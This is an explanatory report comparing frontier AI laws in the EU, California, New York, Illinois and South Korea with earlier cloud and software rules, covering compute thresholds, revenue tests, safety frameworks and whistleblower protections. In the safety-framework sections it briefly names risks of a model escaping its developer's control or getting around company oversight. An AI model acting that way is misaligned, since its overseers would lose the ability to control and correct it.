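# Laws that directly bind frontier AI developers and deployers, compared with earlier rules for cloud and software

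## What binds AI developers directly, and how cloud and software were regulated before

Frontier AI regulation is the law aimed at companies that build or deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before 2023, a company could train a model of any size and sell access to it under much the same law that covered spreadsheet programs and email services. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have statutes in force written for frontier AI companies, and New York and Illinois have passed statutes that start to apply in January 2027. The US federal government has no equivalent statute, but it has used export law and its purchasing power against one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

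The statutes are more alike than their origins would suggest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. Four measures recur: a written safety framework (the developer's account of how it assesses and limits severe risks), its publication, an assessment of each model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risks found. The nine differ in which models, harms and companies they cover.

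A developer is the company that trains a model or places it on the market under its own name; EU law calls it a provider. A deployer is the company or public body that uses an AI system in its own activities, often one built on somebody else's model. If a hospital summarizes patient notes with Claude, the hospital is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, instead uses "deploy" for something the developer does. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as letting a third party use, change or copy a frontier model, or build it into other software. Under that definition, the hospital does not deploy Claude, because it only uses the model.

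### What counts as a direct constraint

A direct constraint is a legal duty or prohibition addressed to the developer or deployer itself. Many government actions on AI are not direct constraints. SB 53's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, is a subsidy. Export controls on chips bind the chip maker and its distributors, though they may also leave a developer short of chips.

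Voluntary commitments are harder to classify because they tend to become binding. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and no authority can fine them for falling short. The California legislature then took the same practice as its starting point. It found in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. So the statute requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though they still choose most of its content. Similarly, companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but the EU AI Act duties it spells out bind them either way.

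### The kinds of instrument, and how fast each one moves

A legislature usually needs most of a year to make a statute. SB 53 entered the California legislature on January 7, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act has taken longer. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. The legislature then replaced the whole text through an amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies can plan around a statute because undoing it takes another statute, a court ruling, or a federal law that displaces it (preemption).

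An agency can write rules only within the powers that a statute gives it. In the United States, it normally publishes a draft, takes comments and then issues a final text, which takes months or years, although it can skip the comment stage in urgent or national security matters. An agency can withdraw a rule faster than the formal procedure suggests. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to model weights. Four months later, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

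An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it binds a private company only where a statute gives the president that power. A later president can revoke it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, lasted until President Trump took office in January 2025, but CSIS traces the compute threshold in most state bills back to it. Under President Trump's own Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, the government asks developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that the order expressly declines to create any mandatory license, but that refusing might bring national security scrutiny. The order therefore puts no duty on developers on its face, though it is unclear whether a company can comfortably refuse. TechTarget raises the same doubt about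 vendors that sell to federal agencies.

A license is an agency's permission to do something that a statute or rule otherwise forbids. The agency decides case by case who may go ahead, an arrangement known as prior authorization. The prohibition can cover a whole industry, or an agency can impose it on one company by directive. The Commerce Department does this with "is-informed" letters, which tell a company that it now needs a license for a specified export. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it does not publish them.

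This last instrument can force a developer to respond within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), one such directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it announced that day that it was switching off both models for everyone. No other department had reviewed the directive beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

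Two weeks after the first letter, a second one exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, and by mid-July Commerce had dropped the license requirement for both models. In the withdrawal letter, Commerce recorded security commitments by Anthropic and reserved the right to reconsider "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The commitments are therefore voluntary only in a fairly weak sense, because Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke them.

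A contract term binds a company because the company agreed to it, and either side can try to change it at the next negotiation. Any customer can ask for terms, but a government buys on such a scale that its terms can work like rules. Unlike private buyers, it can also designate a supplier a supply chain risk. The US Department of War did this to Anthropic on March 3, 2026, under two separate statutes, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains, after the company refused to lift contractual limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On September 25, more than six months after the designations, a divided appeals court upheld the other in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

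Liability differs from all of these because a court imposes it after harm has happened, when an injured party sues under the general law of negligence, contract or defective products. The process is slow, and a developer may not know for years what standard of care applied to it. But liability requires no threshold or list of covered companies.

### Model, weights, API, cloud service

For legal purposes, a model is a program whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. SB 53 defines three nested categories. An AI model infers from its input how to generate output. A foundation model is an AI model with a broad training set, a general purpose and the ability to adapt to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total, including any later fine-tuning. This total is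 called training compute.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They can be copied onto a disk, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. With an API (application programming interface), the customer's program sends a request over the network to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the output. API access to a model is one kind of cloud service, meaning computing power, storage or software that a provider runs on its own machines and rents out over the network.

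The difference between offering a model through an API and publishing its weights matters in law for two reasons. First, a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, even under a government order. Anthropic could obey the June directive within hours only because its customers had no copies of the weights. Second, older legal categories depend on whether something changes hands, most clearly in US export law. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code moves to the user. An alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that industry relied widely on these opinions, that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and that the letter to Anthropic nonetheless treated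 API access as a controlled release. SB 53 avoids this problem by defining "deploy" to cover both use and copying, so a developer must publish a transparency report whether it opens an API or posts the weights.

### The earlier default for software and cloud

For most of the history of commercial software, companies in the United States and Europe could sell products such as databases and word processors without a regulator examining or approving them first. They routinely shipped products with known faults and fixed them later. There were narrow exceptions: regulators approved the software in aircraft and medical devices as part of the whole machine, and the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as a munition until the 1990s.

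When software failed, the license usually determined who paid for the damage. Vendors licensed copies instead of selling them, and used the license to disclaim warranties and cap damages, often at the price of the product. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor had submitted a bid about $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its bidding program. The Supreme Court of Washington State enforced the license's cap, so the contractor could recover no more than its license fee. Consumers in Europe had better protection against one-sided terms, but contracts between businesses there limited liability in much the same way.

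General consumer and privacy law covered some of what the license left open. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in almost any trade, and from the late 1990s it pursued companies that broke their own privacy policies. No general federal statute required a company to have a privacy policy, but once a company published one, the FTC could enforce it. SB 53 similarly bans materially misleading statements about a safety framework, but it also requires large developers to publish one. The EU went further with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has put duties on anyone who handles personal data. It divides those duties between the company that decides why to use the data and the company that processes it on instruction, which is typically the cloud provider's role. This division is a rough precedent for the one between AI deployers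 and developers.

Sensitive sectors had stricter rules, which mostly applied to software indirectly. Bank regulators imposed duties on banks, which passed them on to cloud providers by contract. US health privacy rules worked the same way until 2013, when they began to bind hospitals' suppliers directly. Security duties came later, once thousands of businesses depended on a few providers. US states required notice of data breaches, and the EU made cloud companies manage security risks and report serious incidents. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 regulates the product itself. From December 2027, its main duties will require software makers to meet security requirements before sale. Software makers were therefore already losing some of their freedom to release products when the AI statutes arrived.

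- **2003:** California's data breach notification law takes effect.
- **2006:** Amazon Web Services starts renting out storage and computing power.
- **2009–2014:** The Commerce Department issues its three opinions on remote use of software.
- **2011:** The US government sets up FedRAMP, a common security approval for the cloud services its agencies buy.
- **2018:** The GDPR and the EU's first network security duties for cloud providers begin to apply.
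- **2023:** Executive Order 14110 introduces the threshold of 10^26 operations.
- **2024:** The EU enacts the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.
- **2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110; the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply; California enacts SB 53.
- **2026:** SB 53 takes effect; Executive Order 14409 and the directive to Anthropic follow within ten days of each other in June.

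### Five questions for comparing two instruments

Legal form alone says little about how heavily an instrument weighs on a company. Five questions bring out the rest.

1. What triggers it? The trigger may be a property of the model or the company, such as training compute or annual revenue. It may also be an event, a sale to a particular buyer, or a letter.
2. Does it act before or after release? A duty to publish a document on launch day is lighter than a duty to wait for approval, even if the paperwork is identical.
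3. What object does it regulate? Candidates include the model, a copy of the weights, remote access, a particular use, and the company's own documents.
4. Who checks compliance? GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's answer: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify it. Illinois adds independent auditors whom the developer must hire, a first for a US state AI law according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.
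5. What is the sanction? California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, as National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) sets out. For a supplier to government, exclusion from contracts can cost far more.

A company that sells an ordinary invoicing program by subscription to small businesses in the United States and Europe takes on legal duties when the invoices contain personal data, when a breach occurs, or when a customer is in a regulated trade. The program's power and the cost of building it trigger no rules. As of December 2026, almost all the rules apply after release, and the company needs nobody's approval to launch or change the product. The rules govern the data and the seller's conduct, and hardly ever what the program can do. Customers do most of the checking, through security questionnaires and private audit reports, while a regulator tends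 to get involved only after a complaint or a breach. A disappointed customer gets whatever the license allows, often no more than the fees already paid. The larger penalties are in privacy law, where a GDPR fine can reach 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

### The AI instruments in force in December 2026

Two statutes are close to taking effect but do not yet impose their main duties. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day, though its framework and audit duties wait until January 1, 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The June license requirement for Anthropic's models has gone. The main instruments that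 remain are these:

| Instrument | Legal form | Date | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans on certain practices | EU regulation | Applies from February 2, 2025 | Developers and deployers |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | EU regulation | Applies from August 2, 2025 | Developers |
| California SB 53 | State statute | In force January 1, 2026 | Developers |
| Supply chain risk designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Individual directive under a purchasing statute | Issued March 3, 2026; upheld September 25, 2026 | Anthropic, through federal contracts |
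| Executive Order 14409 | Executive order | Signed June 2, 2026 | Federal agencies; voluntary for developers |

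## Working out which companies and models are covered

Most of these laws bind a company only if the company or its model meets a criterion in the law, and the company usually has to assess this itself. Legislators and agencies have used five kinds of criteria: the amount of computation used to train the model, the developer's revenue, where the developer operates or sells, a formal decision by an authority, and the model's measured capability.

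Two invented companies show how the tests combine. Company A trained a model with 1 trillion active parameters (the weights the model uses for any one piece of text) on 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and had revenue of $2 billion last year. Company B has a model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, and had revenue of $200 million. Both sell API access in California, New York, Illinois, the EU and South Korea.

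### Training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backward through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations.

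This gives 6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP for Company A and 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP for Company B.

All three American states set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, a figure from Executive Order 14110. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition of a frontier model as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Company A is above the threshold, and Company B is at 60 percent of it. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so Company A became one before it finished its model.

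The EU has two lower thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the smaller one at 10^23 FLOP. Above it, a model that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose model. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold can count if it has unusually broad abilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

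The AI Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore belongs in the systemic-risk tier. Both companies are well past that threshold. Each should have estimated its compute before its main training run began, and notified the European Commission within two weeks of knowing it would cross the threshold. The Commission wants the estimate to two significant figures, with a description of the method.

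South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also uses a compute threshold. Its enforcement decree applies the safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but only if they also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to life, physical safety or basic rights. Company A meets the compute threshold, but Company B does not.

### What the estimate leaves out

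The formula covers the computation for one pass over a fixed set of training data. That was most of the computation used to train 2023 models, but it can be much less than the total now.

Reinforcement learning is probably the largest omission. The model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the better ones. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. At Company B's size, that is 4 × 10^12 operations per token, so 10 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would take B to the American threshold. The state statutes count reinforcement learning, along with fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a company in B's position needs to keep a running total of operations. The European Commission likewise tells providers below its threshold to keep monitoring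 throughout the model's life.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is a harder case. If Company B had a model of A's size write 5 trillion tokens, the writing alone would take about 10^25 operations. A recital of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the count. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, objected that much synthetic data never reaches the final training set, so the compute behind it has no direct connection to the model. The objection has some merit as a point about measurement, but a developer that generates ten drafts and keeps the best has arguably used all ten. The American statutes do not mention synthetic data, and it is unclear whether generating it counts as part of "the original training run".

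Fine-tuning somebody else's model raises a different problem, since the original developer did most of the computing. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Company A's model, a third is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as Company B's entire training run. Few customers will ever use that much. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the customer doesn't know the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, some eighteen times lower than the threshold based on A's actual figure.

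California and New York reach a similar result by defining a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power. A startup that lightly fine-tunes a very large open-weight model has not itself used that much, even if the resulting model took more than 10^26 operations in total. The Illinois definition is shorter and a little more open to dispute. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* notes that the New York act does not cover companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models. According to CSIS, California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have imposed duties on compute providers and auditors.

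Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The final version dropped distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If a third company distilled A's model into one that took 10^24 FLOP to train, no state statute would apply to the smaller model.

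### Revenue

In all three states, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The figure includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Company A qualifies. If reinforcement learning took Company B past 10^26 operations, it would have only the lighter duties, such as a basic transparency report and incident reporting, unless a large parent company controlled it.

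Earlier drafts used spending instead. SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. The California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis lists a separate test for fine-tuned models at 3 × 10^25 operations. New York's first version also used compute costs. The National Law Review reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated the revenue test to match California's. Revenue is much easier to check because it already appears in a company's accounts. However, a laboratory with billions in investment and no product could train the largest model in the world and still avoid the heavier duties. The EU's model tiers have no revenue test. The EU rules cover Company B and the state rules don't, because the EU's compute thresholds are lower.

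### Place of business or market

New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. SB 53 has no such clause. MultiState suggests the New York wording could help the act survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade in other states. Unlike California, New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities for academic research.

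The EU AI Act applies to any provider that supplies a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges. A provider based outside the Union must first appoint a representative there. Offering access to a model through an API counts as supplying it. The European Commission also counts a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. If a customer builds a developer's model into a product for the EU market, the developer keeps the duties that apply to the model unless it has explicitly ruled out distribution there, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains.

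A provider that placed a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025, has until August 2, 2027 to comply.

South Korea's act applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any of three size thresholds, the easiest of which is 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in annual sales of AI services. Company B would probably need a representative, even though the act's safety duties do not apply to its model.

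### Official designation

The European Commission can decide to put a model in the systemic-risk tier even if the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. The European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

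Company B could instead try to leave the tier. It may argue in its notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission expects benchmark results, actual or forecast. It treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, which should help B as competitors release stronger models, but it will also consider that B exceeded the threshold sixfold. Good safeguards will not remove B from the tier, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. Publishing the weights would not help either, since the Act's open-source exemptions do not apply to this tier. B has to comply until the Commission tells it that its argument has succeeded.

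None of the three state statutes contains a comparable power to designate.

### Tested capability

Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities instead of compute or revenue. A model that performs well enough is a "covered frontier model", and so a candidate for the federal government's pre-release review. The benchmark measures what worries the government more directly than a count of arithmetic operations does. But a company cannot look up the passing score, and a model must exist before it can be tested. If Company B had concentrated on programming and security work, its smaller model could qualify while Company A's does not.

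| Regime | Main test | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York and Illinois from January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Yes, with heavier duties | No |
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP and broad abilities | Yes | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Yes | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption |
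| South Korea, safety duties | At least 10^26 FLOP, advanced technology and serious risk | Probably | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified cyber benchmark | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |

### The dispute over compute thresholds

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, his main objection was to its coverage. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 demands much less of the companies it covers, so signing it was less of a reversal than it appears, but the law does not address his objection.

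DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, illustrates the objection. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Its base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning added comparatively little. A model close to the best of its day therefore used about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of the American threshold.

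Efficiency gains should produce more such cases. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the size and cost of AI models, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate has held, a level of performance that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026. The thresholds also don't count the computation a model does while answering, although models often do better when they use more of it.

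Defenders reply that compute is the only relevant number a developer knows before training. Companies reserve chips months ahead, so they can tell early whether a rule will apply, whereas benchmarks can't be run until a model exists. The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" but still considers it the most suitable test for now, partly because small companies can work it out easily. This seems right, but outsiders can rarely check the figure. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to look for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

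Another reply is that governments can update the threshold. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without going back to the legislature. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature has to enact them. So far, the power to update has had little practical effect. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

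Updating the threshold also cannot answer both complaints. Bertuzzi worries that a threshold set in 2023 will soon cover tens of additional models, many presumably well behind the frontier. Newsom worried that dangerous models would fall below the threshold. Raising it would ease Bertuzzi's concern but worsen Newsom's.

Designation is then the only way to cover a small but dangerous model, and only the EU has that power. The same internal note listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside. In California, a new model like R1 would fall outside SB 53. The legislature found that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

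A compute threshold works fairly well if the law aims to get early warning from the companies at the frontier. Large developers also benefit from efficiency gains and use them to build still stronger models, so a dangerous ability will usually appear first in a model built with a great deal of compute. The threshold is a poor way to control that ability once models built with less compute have it.

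The thresholds also cover very different numbers of models. When the Commission's guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Epoch AI's counts from around the same time showed just over 30 models above 10^25 and only a few, such as xAI's Grok 3, above 10^26. All three numbers will be higher in December 2026, but it is hard to say by how much because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

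### Coverage tests for cloud and software

The EU's rules for cloud and online services cover companies based on their size or how many people depend on them, regardless of how they built their products.

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of its population. The Commission can adjust the number if the population changes. Compute thresholds aren't tied to a comparable figure, which is part of why updating them is contentious. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, so outsiders can see which ones are close to the threshold. The strictest duties start four months after the Commission formally designates a service. By contrast, Company B's duties in the systemic-risk tier began when it met the threshold, without anyone having to make a decision.

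NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, generally applies to companies based on their sector and size. Cloud providers and data centers are in the listed sectors, and are generally covered if they have at least 50 staff, or if their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Certain services, such as domain name registries, are covered regardless of size. If API access to a model counts as a cloud service, which is arguable, Companies A and B would almost certainly be large enough to be covered.

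DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, comes closest to the AI Act's power of designation. European financial regulators decide which technology suppliers are critical based on how many financial firms rely on them, how important those firms are, whether the suppliers support essential functions, and how easily customers could replace them. The regulators named the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A supplier can object before the decision, and one they have not designated can ask to be. Regulators can make these judgments because financial firms already use the services and must keep a register of their suppliers, whereas a model still in training has no customers yet.

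## Safety frameworks and independent audits

Once Company A knows it is a large frontier developer, its main task is to write down its safety practices and follow them. Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force so far. New York and Illinois copied most of its wording, so a company that meets California's requirement has done most of the work needed to meet the other two.

### The California duty, step by step

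SB 53's framework duty covers only "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A model that gave millions of people slightly wrong medical advice would fall outside the definition. So would a crash in a company's share price, because lost equity value doesn't count as damage.

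The company must first write the framework, which has to cover ten topics listed in the statute's text in AGORA. The central ones are how the company sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests models against them, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The company must also explain how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and makes sure its staff follow the process. The last topic is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company decides how to address each topic, so it could set its bioweapons threshold much higher than a rival's and still comply.

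The company must then post the framework on its website and follow it. The duty to follow it makes the framework's commitments legally binding. If Company A commits in its framework to test for bioweapons knowledge before every release and skips the test once, it has broken the statute, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller frontier developers need only list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their safety frameworks. Most leading developers already release a system card, a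 long document about the model's testing, with each model, and this can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

The company may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state.

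The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows the framework, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

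### Whistleblowers

Outsiders can't see most of what a framework describes, so SB 53 also protects employees who report problems. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the statute. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

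SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of the workforce. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A contractor who tests models doesn't qualify, and neither does a product engineer who happens to see an alarming test result. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of illegal conduct, so it gives less protection to someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

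European law protects a wider group. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and it covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. It, too, protects reports of legal breaches more clearly than reports of dangers.

### What New York and Illinois change

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three state laws. New York's amended RAISE Act covers the same ten topics as SB 53, but the New York State Senate text requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. This wording gives New York's enforcers a slightly better argument against a vague framework.

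The larger difference is who supervises companies. New York is setting up a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and, as DWT notes, has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. The office can write regulations, a broad power that California's agency lacks. It may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks or to publish more information. New York could eventually settle some of the detail that California leaves to companies. However, the act refers to further reporting and publication, and it is less clear that the office could dictate what counts as a safe threshold.

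A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's significant owners and its contacts for official inquiries. The company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs. New York's act has no whistleblower section or audit requirement.

Illinois requires a similar statement, renewable every year. Its whistleblower section repeats California's duties but omits the attorney's fee awards, shifted burden of proof and special injunctions that help employees in court. Large developers must also provide machine-readable risk summaries in their transparency reports, which should make models easier to compare.

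The Illinois act requires transparency reports starting January 1, 2027, and a large developer's report must summarize the assessments it made under its framework. But the act doesn't require a framework until January 1, 2028. In practice, Company A can use the framework it already has for California.

### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and mostly requires documentation. The provider must record how it trained and tested the model, and give that record to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules) or to national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who have opted out of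 data mining, and publish a summary of the training content on the AI Office's template. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

Article 55 adds safety duties for that tier, which includes both Company A and Company B. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article gives no thresholds or test methods.

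The Code of Practice fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. A much longer chapter on safety and security turns Article 55 into ten commitments.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model has reached the threshold. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The American statutes have no equivalent of the manipulation risk. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, usually based on the model's capabilities, and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that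 level, the company must not release it until further safeguards bring the risk down.

The signatory then writes a Model Report, which covers much the same topics as an American transparency report but in far more detail. It must normally send the report to the AI Office by the day it releases the model, though a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. The AI Office sees the full framework and Model Report, except what national security law keeps secret. The signatory publishes only summaries, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office therefore sees more than California's attorney general does, though the European public may see less than Californians do.

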